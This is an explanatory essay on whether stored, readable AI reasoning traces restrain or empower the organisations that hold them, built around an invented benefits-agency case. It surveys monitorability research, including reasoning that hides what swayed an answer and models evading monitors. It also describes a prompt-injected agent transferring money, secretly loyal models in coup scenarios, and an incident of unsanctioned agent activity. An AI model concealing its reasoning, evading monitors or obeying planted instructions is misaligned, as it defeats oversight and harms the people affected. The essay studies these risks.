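# Logged and readable AI reasoning: a check on power and an instrument of it

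## What is recorded when an AI system reasons, and who can read it

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer or takes an action. This text is called the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. People can read much of it and software can store it, so there is now often a written record of how an AI system reached a decision. Companies keep these records to find faults and control costs, and governments have begun to require some of them by law. Some researchers expect the records to restrain the organisations that run AI systems, because misconduct becomes harder to hide. Others expect them to give those organisations a new way to watch workers, users and citizens. A third view is that the outcome depends on who holds the records and who can demand to see them.

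### Traces and logs

Models write reasoning because it helps them reach better answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this text as a form of working memory. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information from later layers can return to earlier ones only through the text the model has written, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through that text. Developers mostly reward the final answer in training and leave the reasoning alone, so the reasoning may contain things they have trained the model to keep out of its answers. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models* gives the length of the reasoning for one response as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

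A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system received, did and produced. Ordinary software has had logs for decades, and a log need not contain any reasoning.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an AI agent by a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the result and repeats. The software around the model turns its output into actions and feeds the results back in. An agent trace is a log of one such run, containing the reasoning trace, the tool calls and their results.

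*Thinking Mode*, documentation from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives an example in which a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model reasons that it needs the date first and calls a date tool, which returns 19 April 2026. It then reasons that tomorrow is the 20th, calls a weather tool, gets "Cloudy 7~13°C" and answers. The two calls, their results and the answer make up a plain log. The model's reasoning forms a separate trace, which on its own would give no independent evidence that the model looked anything up.

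Engineers use the words "trace" and "log" more loosely. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a trace is any complete record of a run, while logs are structured lists of events for debugging and audit. In OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such data, a trace consists of timed steps called "spans". *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which each agent writes its own log, so anyone following a request between agents has to combine several logs.

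A record can meet all these standards and still hold no reasoning. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging tools commonly keep inputs, results and runtime data, but less consistently keep an agent's reasoning or the permissions it acted under. They attribute this gap to what logging software can access. The software can observe a tool call directly, but it can store reasoning only if something exposes it first.

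### A refused claim

An invented case shows what one of these records might hold. A public benefits agency uses an AI agent to assess claims for housing support. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The company that developed the model and sells access to it is the provider. Where the difference does not matter, either one is called an operator. A caseworker passes the agent a claim. The agent checks the income register, reads three months of bank statements and finds a deposit of €900 that the claim form does not mention. The agency's standing instructions are to count unexplained deposits as income. That puts the applicant over the limit, so the agent recommends refusal and the caseworker accepts the recommendation. The applicant, who had borrowed the €900 from a relative, gets a refusal letter. The applicant is the affected person, someone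 about whom an AI system decides or advises, whether or not they use it.

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) sets out a format that would capture most of this run. Each entry has an identifier, a precise time and codes linking it to its run and step. The entries cover the agent's internal operations, its exchanges with the model (prompts, replies and any reasoning the software can extract) and its contact with outside systems such as databases. If we add the permissions that Wang and colleagues look for and the caseworker's response, the agent trace would look like this.

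| Field | Content in this case | Reveals something about |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and times | Run number, caseworker's login, time of each step | Caseworker |
| Standing instructions | The agency's rules for the agent, including the one on deposits | Agency's instructions |
| Request | The claim form, with the caseworker's note that the income looks too low | Applicant, caseworker |
| Permissions | Authority to read the register and bank statements, none to issue a decision | Agency's instructions |
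| Tool calls and results | Register query and bank statements | Applicant; agency's instructions, through the choice of sources |
| Reasoning trace | Text on whether the €900 is a loan or income, then the application of the rule | Applicant, agency's instructions, provider's model; caseworker, if the text takes up the note |
| Running data | Model version, tokens used, duration, errors | Provider's model |
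| Recommendation | Refusal, income above the limit | Applicant, provider's model |
| Caseworker's response | Acceptance after 40 seconds, no changes | Caseworker |

A reasoning trace may not match the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported that models very often base decisions on factors they leave out of their written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore call traces incomplete representations, but say they can still help a reader catch misbehaviour. Researchers are now trying to measure how much traces help.

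*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records *from* a system, which describe how it ran, and records *about* a system, which describe how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it. Everything in the table is a record from the system. At the benefits office, records about the system would include the contract with the provider, the risk assessment, the results of any tests on old claims and the manual for training caseworkers. The agent trace contains the deposit rule, but why the agency adopted that rule, and whether anyone objected, would be recorded in the risk assessment or meeting minutes, if anywhere.

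Software can write an agent trace without human help, but Chappidi and colleagues point out that a person has to enter some information, such as the reasons behind a user's action. The trace in the table records that the caseworker accepted after 40 seconds, but not why.

### Who sees what

Suppose the agency's agent runs on a closed service, where customers send requests to a model on the provider's computers. The agency sends the provider the caseworker's note, the claim form, the bank statements and its own instructions. The model generates its reasoning on the provider's computers, and only the provider can read all of it.

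According to *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting lets customers read the raw chain of thought. On newer Claude models, the reasoning field is empty by default. A customer can request a summary written by a different model, but pays for the full reasoning either way. The customer also receives the full reasoning as an encrypted block and sends it back unchanged with later requests, so that Anthropic's servers can decrypt it and the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. On several models, asking for the reasoning in the answer itself may lead to a refusal.

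OpenAI keeps the raw text of its models' reasoning to itself and offers a summary to customers who opt in, some of whom must first verify their organisation. In Google's *Gemini thinking*, the default is to return only the final output. A summary is optional, and every reasoning step has an encrypted signature attached.

If OpenAI has agreed to retain none of a customer's data, the customer must store the model's encrypted reasoning between requests. The customer may then hold the only lasting copy, which it cannot read.

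Access used to be wider. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return summaries. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (June 2025) still ranked Anthropic as the most open developer because it showed its models' full reasoning. How much a deployer can see is a product decision that the provider can change with the next model.

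The AgentTrace software logs reasoning when the model's reply contains a marked-off passage of it, and otherwise passes the reply through. If the agency used a closed service, the reasoning row of its dashboard table would hold a summary or nothing, while the rows on the applicant and the caseworker would be complete. McCanna describes finding the same gap on a home machine in *The text in Claude Code's “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a record of each session to the user's disk. McCanna opened one to read the reasoning and found a 600-character signature but no reasoning text. McCanna gathered from the documentation that the full version required an enterprise agreement, which a large agency might be able to negotiate but an individual could not.

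Providers withhold reasoning text partly to prevent adversarial distillation, in which someone uses one model's outputs to train another without permission. Reasoning is a prime target because it lays out how the model reaches its answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from July 2026, manipulated exchanges with its models to extract protected reasoning without breaking the encryption. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from that November, also presents the secrecy of exact traces as a matter of cyber safety. The risk of copying is a good reason not to publish traces in bulk, but a weaker reason to refuse a single one to a tribunal, because the strength of the copy depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains, as Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains.

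The other worry is that letting users read the reasoning would make it a poorer guide to what the model is doing. Korbak and colleagues argue that developers would come under pressure to train it to "look safe" and to avoid legal and reputational trouble. They do not recommend for or against showing it to users. Citing the same pressure, Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, declines to recommend public disclosure. This argument does extend to courts, because legal risk is one of the pressures. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes graded access instead, with full traces for businesses that use AI in critical work and auditable records for regulators of high-risk systems.

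A regulator or court usually sees only the records it asks for, and only if somebody has kept them. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, so authorities have something to request. Chappidi and colleagues also cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets judicial and administrative authorities obtain records about the users of a service. Such a power can expose the people who use a system without revealing how the system works. If a tribunal ordered the benefits office to produce its agent trace, it would get every row of the table except the reasoning, which would be summarized, encrypted or blank. The tribunal would have to ask the provider for the full text, and the provider may not have kept a copy.

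The applicant has no account with the provider and no login at the agency, so none of the settings above applies to them. They see the letter and anything else the agency chooses to share or an authority requires it to share.

Developers of open-weight models publish the model itself, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, documentation for software that runs such models, shows DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 writing their reasoning as plain text between an opening and a closing marker. DeepSeek's hosted service also returns the full chain of thought as readable text. A benefits office that ran one of these models on its own machines would hold the complete trace and could give it to a tribunal without asking anyone. The applicant would still have only the letter, because open weights give access to the deployer, who decides whether to share the trace.

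### From a record to an account

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wrote the definition of accountability that Chappidi and colleagues, among others, apply to algorithms. Under this definition, an actor owes an explanation of some conduct (the account) to a body (the forum). The forum can examine the account and respond to it, and its response can have consequences for the actor.

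A record can at most supply material for the account. The benefits office could keep a flawless agent trace of every claim for ten years and still answer to nobody if no forum had the right to see the traces, the staff to understand them, or the power to reverse a refusal. Chappidi and colleagues ask that the information be relevant to the relationship, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the forum. An encrypted block is not comprehensible. A summary may be comprehensible but inaccurate, and the deployer has no full text to check it against.

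Bovens's scheme also doesn't specify who should occupy which role. Chappidi and colleagues observe that any record-keeping can count as supporting accountability of some kind, provided it helps someone give an account to a forum. For example, when the agency is the actor and a tribunal is the forum, the entry for the caseworker's 40 seconds is evidence that human review of refusals is a formality. When the caseworker is the actor and a line manager is the forum, the same entry is grounds for a warning, or for praise if the office has a target for claims per hour. The bank statements in the same trace can also make the applicant an actor who must explain €900 to a fraud investigator.

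## The case that readable reasoning restrains the powerful

People who run governments and companies have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can talk. The case for readable reasoning starts from this dependence and has four steps:

1. Subordinates know what their superiors asked of them. They can refuse, leak it, or testify about it years later.
2. AI agents can take over the subordinates' work, and a superior doesn't have to win them over.
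3. If the agents write out their reasoning and someone stores it, there is again evidence of what the superior wanted and why each decision came out as it did.
4. Somebody other than the superior can read that evidence and act on it.

### The missing subordinate

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state, gives the political version of the first two steps. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and a workforce, so they keep some power. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. If machines that obeyed one person replaced the soldiers, that person would no longer have to persuade anybody.

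This can happen without anyone planning a coup at the start. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction, after managers argue that stricter ethical limits would hurt productivity. In another, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which the robots should obey when the two conflict.

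These scenarios assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy. Forethought also describes a less dramatic danger, in which a head of state replaces government employees with loyal AI systems. This would remove a check on power, because human employees use discretion in how they carry out orders and sometimes refuse or blow the whistle. That check matters most in bodies that exist to limit executive power, such as electoral commissions.

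The everyday version doesn't require superhuman AI. Suppose the head of the benefits office wants spending down before the next budget, and decides to refuse applicants who have appealed in the past whenever their files contain a pretext. If the office has thirty human caseworkers, all thirty have to be told. Some will object, one may go to a journalist, and a tribunal can question any of them later. If the office uses an AI agent, the head adds a line to its standing instructions, and the caseworker who accepts its recommendations in 40 seconds may never see that line.

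A stored trace can preserve knowledge of the order, but unlike the thirty caseworkers, it can't refuse the order or call a journalist. For refusal and reporting, Forethought wants developers to train models to follow the law and to configure them for "AI whistleblowing", which means alerting independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. It also wants AI companies to log how people use their models and review the logs together with information about each user's role and duties. A single session of coup planning may look like lawful lobbying, and the pattern may only emerge over many sessions.

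Engineers and regulators call the underlying requirement auditability. Authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during a run and afterwards, from records that nobody can quietly alter. Many also require legibility, meaning that those people can understand what they find. Neither requirement specifies who authorises them. If the head of the benefits office chooses the auditors, the office's agents can be fully auditable and still keep the line about appeals.

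### What a reader could find

An agent's reasoning trace can show why it did something, as well as what it did. Korbak and colleagues give the example of an agent whose trace included "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Someone had planted an instruction in a web page, and the agent had obeyed it. A log of the tool calls alone would contain the page visit and the transfer, but an investigator would have to guess how the two were connected.

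At the benefits office, the refusal letter gives income above the limit as the reason. The log contains the instruction about past appeals among pages of other rules, but nothing shows whether it affected this claim. The reasoning trace might record that the applicant appealed in March, that the instruction to look for grounds for refusal therefore applies, and that the €900 deposit would serve as grounds. A tribunal that read this would know the deposit was a pretext.

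The trace could matter even more if someone had trained the preference for refusals into the model instead of putting it in the instructions, because the rest of the log would then look clean. But it would be unwise to count on the trace in that case. Forethought warns that a developer could deliberately train a model to seem trustworthy while secretly serving someone's interests, and it asks for auditors who can examine the model's internals, its training data and the code that produced it.

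An AI agent can also rely on an improper ground without being instructed to. Suppose a caseworker's note says that the applicant's income looks too low. If the agent's reasoning trace treats that suspicion as evidence, a reader can see the mistake. If the trace never mentions the note, an auditor can run the same claim many times with and without it. If the agent recommends refusal far more often with the note, then the note influenced its recommendations, even if the traces don't mention it.

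Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace might contain the telling sentence. On hard tasks, a model needs the text as working memory, so at least part of its reasoning has to appear. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning anyway because training has given them a tendency to do so, but Korbak and colleagues do not regard this tendency as robust. The first reason would cover a plan to seize a state, which takes a great deal of reasoning. A reader looking for petty abuses would mostly depend on the second, weaker reason, because deciding that €900 counts as income takes very little reasoning.

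### How much reading the reasoning helps

In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), OpenAI tried to measure "monitorability", which is how well an observer, called the monitor, can tell what an agent did and why, for example whether it cheated or relied on a hint. The monitor is usually another AI model that reads the agent's reasoning, its actions or both. The researchers built 13 evaluations of three types, with 24 test environments in total.

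| Type of test | What the researchers do | A counterpart at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change one thing in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that it swayed the answer | Add or remove the caseworker's note |
| Process | Choose a task with few valid routes, such as a proof that needs certain theorems, and ask which steps the model took | Ask which rules led from the deposit to the refusal |
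| Outcome-property | Measure something about the result independently, such as whether code cheats its tests, and ask the monitor to predict it | Identify wrongful refusals by hand and see whether the monitor picks them out |

A monitor could catch every abuse by flagging every case, so the score has to penalize false alarms. The researchers use a measure called g-mean², which in its basic form multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

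The intervention tests need extra care because a model's answers vary from run to run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how another developer applies OpenAI's publicly released tests to its own model. The testers sample 30 responses with the change and 30 without it. They use some responses to find the problems where the change has an effect and others to calculate the score, because using the same responses for both would favour effects exaggerated by chance.

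OpenAI found that monitors did substantially better in almost every setting when they could read the reasoning than when they could see only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Two large runs of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produces reasoning models, did not materially reduce monitorability, although the researchers warned that much larger runs might.

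The researchers also trained a family of models that differed about a hundredfold in the computing power used for initial training. A smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But it needed more computation to run and was slightly less capable, drawbacks the researchers call a "monitorability tax". This is a problem for the benefits office, because the person who decides whether to accept those drawbacks may be the person the monitoring would restrain.

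In a test resembling cross-examination, the researchers asked a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had relied on a hint, and gave the monitor the new reasoning as well. Monitorability improved, particularly for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time. It improved less when the monitor saw the model's reply but not the reasoning behind it. A deployer on a closed service is in roughly that position, since it can ask the agent why it refused the claim but gets the answer and at most a summary of the reasoning.

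Monitorability was very low on a test called Scruples, which checks whether a monitor can detect reasoning about pleasing the user. This weakness matters most for the benefits office, where an agent that leans towards refusal because a caseworker sounded suspicious is making much the same kind of error.

Newer results are worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a rerun of the tests under ordinary conditions, where nobody encouraged the model to hide anything. Averaged across the tests, Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most trace lengths. Most of the decline came from shorter or nearly empty traces, and the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more.

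On two tests the gap persisted even in long traces. In one of them, Patient Opinion, which uses health questions, the testers introduced a change that shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. If the agency's agent did this, the trace would contain a tidy argument for counting the €900 as income and no sign that the caseworker's note had changed the outcome. A tribunal that read it could be more confident in the refusal than if it had read nothing. However, Astra's final answers on that test acknowledged the influence more often than its predecessor's did.

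Other developers report similar problems. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models and that Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can evade monitors in some tests that push it to do so, but reports that it respects safety and security limits better than its predecessor. It also calls for ways to audit models without relying on their reasoning.

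Reading an AI's reasoning is still better than watching only its actions, including in Astra's case. A trace that records an improper instruction is good evidence that the instruction played a part, but the lack of a record is now poor evidence that there was no such instruction.

### Pamuk's objection

Even complete and accurate traces might not be enough for citizens to hold the powerful to account. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that explanations of algorithmic decisions can still leave citizens dependent on the people they are supposed to check.

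One popular way to honour a legal right to an explanation is to give a counterfactual, a statement of what would have had to differ for the decision to go the other way. The benefits office might tell the applicant that the claim would have succeeded without the €900 deposit. This helps the applicant, who can keep a relative's loan out of the bank account next time. But the applicant must take the advice on trust and learns nothing about whether the rule is fair. The office also gains a say in how a poor household handles its money. In Pamuk's harsher example, parents learn from a child-protection algorithm that they must move house or enter treatment if they want their child back.

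The other common approach is transparency, which means disclosing how the system works. Pamuk objects that this gives the public both too much information and too little. Most people cannot interpret the mass of technical detail without help from experts, often from the company that built the system, who can choose what to explain and what to leave obscure. These experts have their own interests, and existing arrangements for holding officials to account rarely cover them.

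Pamuk wants officials to give a "system-level justification", a public explanation of what the system is for, why it pursues one target and not another, which errors they chose to tolerate, and who gains and loses. Citizens would judge this explanation by political standards, through hearings, legislatures, the press and protest.

Pamuk's best case is the British algorithm that assigned school-leaving grades in 2020, after the pandemic forced exams to be cancelled. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government's explanations let the public connect this pattern to official choices, such as holding down grade inflation, and two senior officials resigned. By Pamuk's account, the algorithm broke no law, so it would have passed a check for legal compliance.

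Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by contrast, published much of the data and method behind a tool that scores children's risk of maltreatment, and it commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is racially biased. Pamuk objects that the dispute has stayed among experts and that officials have never justified their choices in a forum the affected families could reach.

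Part of this critique is weaker when the record is a reasoning trace. Pamuk is writing mainly about statistical models, which experts explain by building a second, simpler model to approximate the first. A trace is already in words, so an applicant who read that the agent had looked for grounds because of an old appeal would not need a data scientist to see the problem.

Outsiders may still need experts in other ways, however. A busy office could produce more reasoning in a week than its critics could read in a year, so the critics would need software to search it and people to run the software. Some traces are also becoming less like ordinary language. Davies and Bearman point to an incident report in which OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts of its agents' reasoning, presumably because outsiders would have struggled to understand the original. Readers of that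 report had to rely on OpenAI's interpretations.

The best reply to Pamuk is that public justification needs records too. The head of the benefits office could give an excellent speech defending the deposit rule while the line about past appeals stayed in the agent's instructions. Contradicting the speech would require evidence from actual decisions. With 5,000 agent traces, an investigator could count how many refusals were based on an unexplained deposit and how many of those applicants had appealed before. That would reveal a pattern across the whole system, which is what Pamuk says individual explanations miss. Pamuk grants that transparency can help citizens contest decisions and that it works best alongside other mechanisms that keep experts in check.

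Forethought's answer to dependence on experts is to have several sets of them. It wants sensitive information about AI projects to reach company employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties, and independent auditors with enough access to verify what the company discloses and whether its redactions are justified. Officials without technical training could then rely on auditors whom the company does not control. This makes it harder for one expert to mislead everybody. But it does not turn expert findings into decisions, as Allegheny shows, so it does not meet Pamuk's demand for a public forum.

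### Who reads

The argument depends most on its fourth step, that an independent reader exists. The systematic readers described so far mostly work for the provider. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use, including use by outside customers, for signs that the model is misbehaving. Restraining the people who give the model its orders is a different task. An agent that carries out the instruction about past appeals is doing what its deployer wants, so a monitor that looks for disobedient models may find nothing to flag.

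Even a provider's own monitoring can be off when it is needed. Davies and Bearman describe an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face as arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents. OpenAI has said its monitoring of reasoning would probably have caught the activity, but it was not running at the time. Forethought foresees a more deliberate gap, in which chief executives demand unmonitored use of their companies' best models on the grounds that monitoring slows them down or creates legal risk.

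Davies and Bearman therefore recommend that developers give raw traces to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the company. Several developers have already shared internal models and their raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, for a pilot risk assessment in early 2026. Google DeepMind has said it may grant similar access when a specific safety question warrants it.

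All of this is voluntary. Davies and Bearman name five indicators they consider most useful for tracking monitorability. They found that each is reported by at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but that none of the companies reports all five. They also observe that OpenAI drew heavy scrutiny for Astra's decline and released the model anyway, so embarrassment alone may not be enough to restrain a company.

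METR and its peers also examine developers' models, not the decisions of the agencies that use them. The refused applicant would need a reader who has the right to open the benefits office's traces, can get the full reasoning from the provider, and does not depend on the head of the office for their job.

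## The case that it hands the powerful a new instrument

An investigator with 5,000 reasoning traces from the benefits office's agent could search them and count how many refusals rested on a pretext. The head of the office already holds those traces and could use the same search software to list the caseworkers who overrule the agent most often, or the charities whose clients keep winning appeals.

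People who take this view accept that records can expose abuse. But outsiders tend to get incomplete records, and get them late, usually after a dispute, while the operator has them from the first day. A legal duty to keep records also gives the operator a respectable reason to collect them. A rule meant to restrain the operator can therefore give it more information about everyone who deals with it.

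### Legibility

In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), the political scientist James C. Scott summarises his argument that states make people "legible" in order to govern them. They arrange names, places and property so that officials can identify and compare people they have never met. In one of his examples, people in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names work well for locals but not for an ambulance dispatcher, so the road is Route 77 on state maps.

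Surnames made it easier for officials to identify people, as road numbers did for roads. Until at least the fourteenth century most Europeans had no permanent surname, which made it very hard to keep tax rolls or conscription lists. In 1427 Florence tried to record its inhabitants' names, ages and wealth, but they understood the purpose and were slow to cooperate, and the attempt failed.

Scott says a state needs legibility to pay a disability benefit as well as to keep watch on political enemies. In a reply, also published by Cato Unbound (2010), the economist Brad DeLong added that states need legibility to protect people from bandits and local bosses, but that even with it they cannot protect people from their own "fits of ideological terror". He thought states had not been very good at constraining their own officials, with or without legibility.

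Measuring something also changes it. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows because this was an easy way to estimate their size. Peasants responded by building houses with fewer openings, which, according to Scott in Cato Unbound, affected their health for over a century. Scott thought large companies simplify the world in much the same way, except that their simplifications have to be profitable.

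AI weakens one of the limits Scott described. Officials had to simplify because no ministry could learn the customs of every village, and an outsider without a map or a register depended on a local guide, who could mislead them. A language model can read thousands of untidy case notes in a day, so the head of a benefits office has less need for standard forms or for a caseworker willing to explain the notes.

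### Capture

Organisations usually have to rearrange work before a computer can record it. The computer scientist Philip Agre, in *Surveillance and capture*, set this process against the more familiar idea of surveillance, which comes from the secret police and pictures somebody watching. Agre called the rearrangement "capture". Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, restates its five phases and uses a library to illustrate several of them:

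1. **Analysis.** An analyst studies an activity and reduces it to basic units. For a library these include patrons, books, and actions such as borrowing a book or declaring it missing.
2. **Articulation.** The analyst writes a grammar of action, a formal set of rules that generates every permitted sequence of those units. A patron can return a book, for example, only after borrowing it.
3. **Imposition.** The organisation induces or obliges people to act in sequences that fit the grammar. The library installs a theft detector and posts a guard by the door, so that nobody leaves with a book they haven't checked out.
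4. **Instrumentation.** The organisation installs a way to record each action, such as bar codes and scanners.
5. **Elaboration.** The records pile up and the organisation finds uses for them. Agre's examples include giving advice and controlling quality, but also marketing, surveillance and the evaluation of performance.

Function creep, using records for purposes other than the one that justified collecting them, happens in the elaboration phase. By then the organisation has paid for the records, so each further use costs little.

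Capture also used to require extra work, which limited it. Agre gives the example of software that records why designers made their choices. If it requires them to break their reasons into very small units, the typing slows the design work and may take more effort than the record is worth. A reasoning model removes much of this effort for the work it takes over, because it writes out reasons as it goes, so nobody at the benefits office has to fill in a form explaining why the €900 looked like income.

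Agre wrote mainly about organisations that capture work for their own ends. Chappidi and colleagues extend the five phases to records that somebody demands for accountability, and they call the result accountability capture. Suppose a regulator asks the benefits office to prove that a person reviews every refusal. The office has to define review as something a computer can record, so it decides that a caseworker must open the file, keep it open for some minimum time and click a button. The system then records a review if a caseworker opens the file, makes coffee and clicks, but not if a caseworker only thinks about the claim on the way home.

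When employers tracked office visits by entry badge, some employees began to swipe in and then leave, a habit known as coffee badging. Amazon responded by counting only stays of at least two hours as visits, which meant also recording when people left. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish between visibility over an organisation, which regulators usually want, and visibility through it, which exposes its users and other outsiders. Visibility over an organisation often exposes its employees too, because their work makes up much of what it does.

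### What record-keepers report

Chappidi and colleagues looked for these effects in practice by surveying 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. They began with 400 professionals with software experience on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and invited those who reported working with algorithmic systems until they had 100 responses. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less.

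| Statement | Respondents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The organisation records information about its system automatically | 87 |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58 |
| The organisation uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47 |
| The organisation keeps records for legal or regulatory compliance | 31 |
| Employees have pushed back or tried to evade record-keeping | 23 |
| Employees changed their behaviour after record-keeping began | 22 |
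| Re-use of the data is a concern | 18 |

More respondents linked records to staff performance than to legal compliance, and few worried about re-use. Both findings fit the pessimistic view. One respondent described people who altered data in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. Others reported that colleagues had become less active, or depressed and less focused.

The same survey also contains the best evidence against the view that record-keeping mostly makes workplaces miserable. Of the 58 people who saw changes in their organisation, 50 called them positive, and some mentioned better compliance, efficiency or employee wellbeing. Several said colleagues had become more careful.

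The makeup of the sample could be part of the explanation. The respondents were paid volunteers on a website who had software experience and built, managed or used these systems, and many of the questions were about how other people had reacted. They were not a random sample, and even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about eight points either side of the 22%. That figure is the share of respondents who had noticed a change in behaviour, so the share of employees who changed could be far higher or lower. The survey also did not cover reasoning traces. It is decent evidence that organisations use records of their systems to manage their staff, but experiments on monitored workers are a better guide to how monitoring affects people.

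### The traceability paradox

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a March 2026 meeting in Valencia, where thirty experts from universities, companies and governments discussed the risks of AI agents. It describes a paradox about traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards how and why a system acted and on whose instruction. To trace an error, somebody has to log who used the system, keep details of each session and preserve some of the content. Those measures may amount to surveillance and erode the privacy of the people they are supposed to protect. For example, a medical agent that could make a catastrophic mistake must leave an audit trail, but the trail may contain intimate facts about patients. Others with access to the data may use it for their own purposes.

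The €900 deposit poses the same problem. To prove that the agent misread it, the applicant needs a trace that includes the bank statement. If the statement names the relative who lent the money, the office now has a record of someone who never applied. Removing the name would protect the relative but could also remove the evidence that the deposit was a loan.

Jenkins and colleagues propose research on several partial remedies, including access based on a person's role, disclosure of selected parts of a record, and shorter retention for routine data than for evidence a regulator may need. They would judge a design by whether developers, courts and affected people can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. The benefits office could keep the full trace in a sealed store that only a tribunal can open and give managers just the totals.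 This is technically plausible, but the head of the office would have to choose it, or someone else would have to impose it. The workshop gathered expert judgement and did not test whether such designs work.

Current practice seems to favour recording what AI agents do over giving people a way to contest it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers, with some technical and policy material. They found that 37 clearly described monitoring traces, but only one clearly described how anyone could contest an agent's action. They chose documents rich in technical detail, and companies may have unpublished appeal procedures, so the count doesn't show how many agents lack one. It does suggest what the people who design agents think is worth describing. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an operator can hold a complete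 trace while the affected person has no notice that an agent acted, no reference number and no way to get a mistake corrected.

### People in the machine's reasoning

An AI agent reasons about whatever people have given it and tends to repeat the details, so a log of its reasoning often contains their information as well as a record of the machine.

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep private data out of their reasoning when told to. They invented 20 user profiles, each with 26 facts such as age and health conditions. They asked models whether to share a given fact in a given situation, such as booking a restaurant table, and instructed the models to write placeholders instead of private data in their reasoning. The eight reasoning models they checked used private data in 19% to 78% of reasoning traces. The model that followed the instruction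 most often wrote a placeholder in about 5% of its traces, and most of the others did so in under 1%.

Longer reasoning sharpened the contrast. When the researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, their answers became about ten percentage points more discreet on average. But the share of traces containing private data rose by about twelve points, so someone who checked only the answers would have wrongly concluded that privacy had improved.

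These were all open models. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) included two closed ones, Claude Opus and OpenAI's o3. Across its six models, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the rate at which personal data reappeared in the output from 52% to 86%. Some of that rise comes from the request itself, which told models to write out steps in a set format. The steps that the closed models wrote out may also not be their hidden reasoning.

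*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, November 2026) tested models in invented services closer to the benefits office, including a hospital portal and a municipal social service. Each model received three people's records and an instruction to disclose data only to the person it concerned. A logged-in user then tried to obtain someone else's record. In all four model families that could reason, protected data sometimes appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. This happened in 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model. One model, Olmo 3 7B Think, copied protected records into up to 32% of its replies even when the question had nothing to do with personal data.

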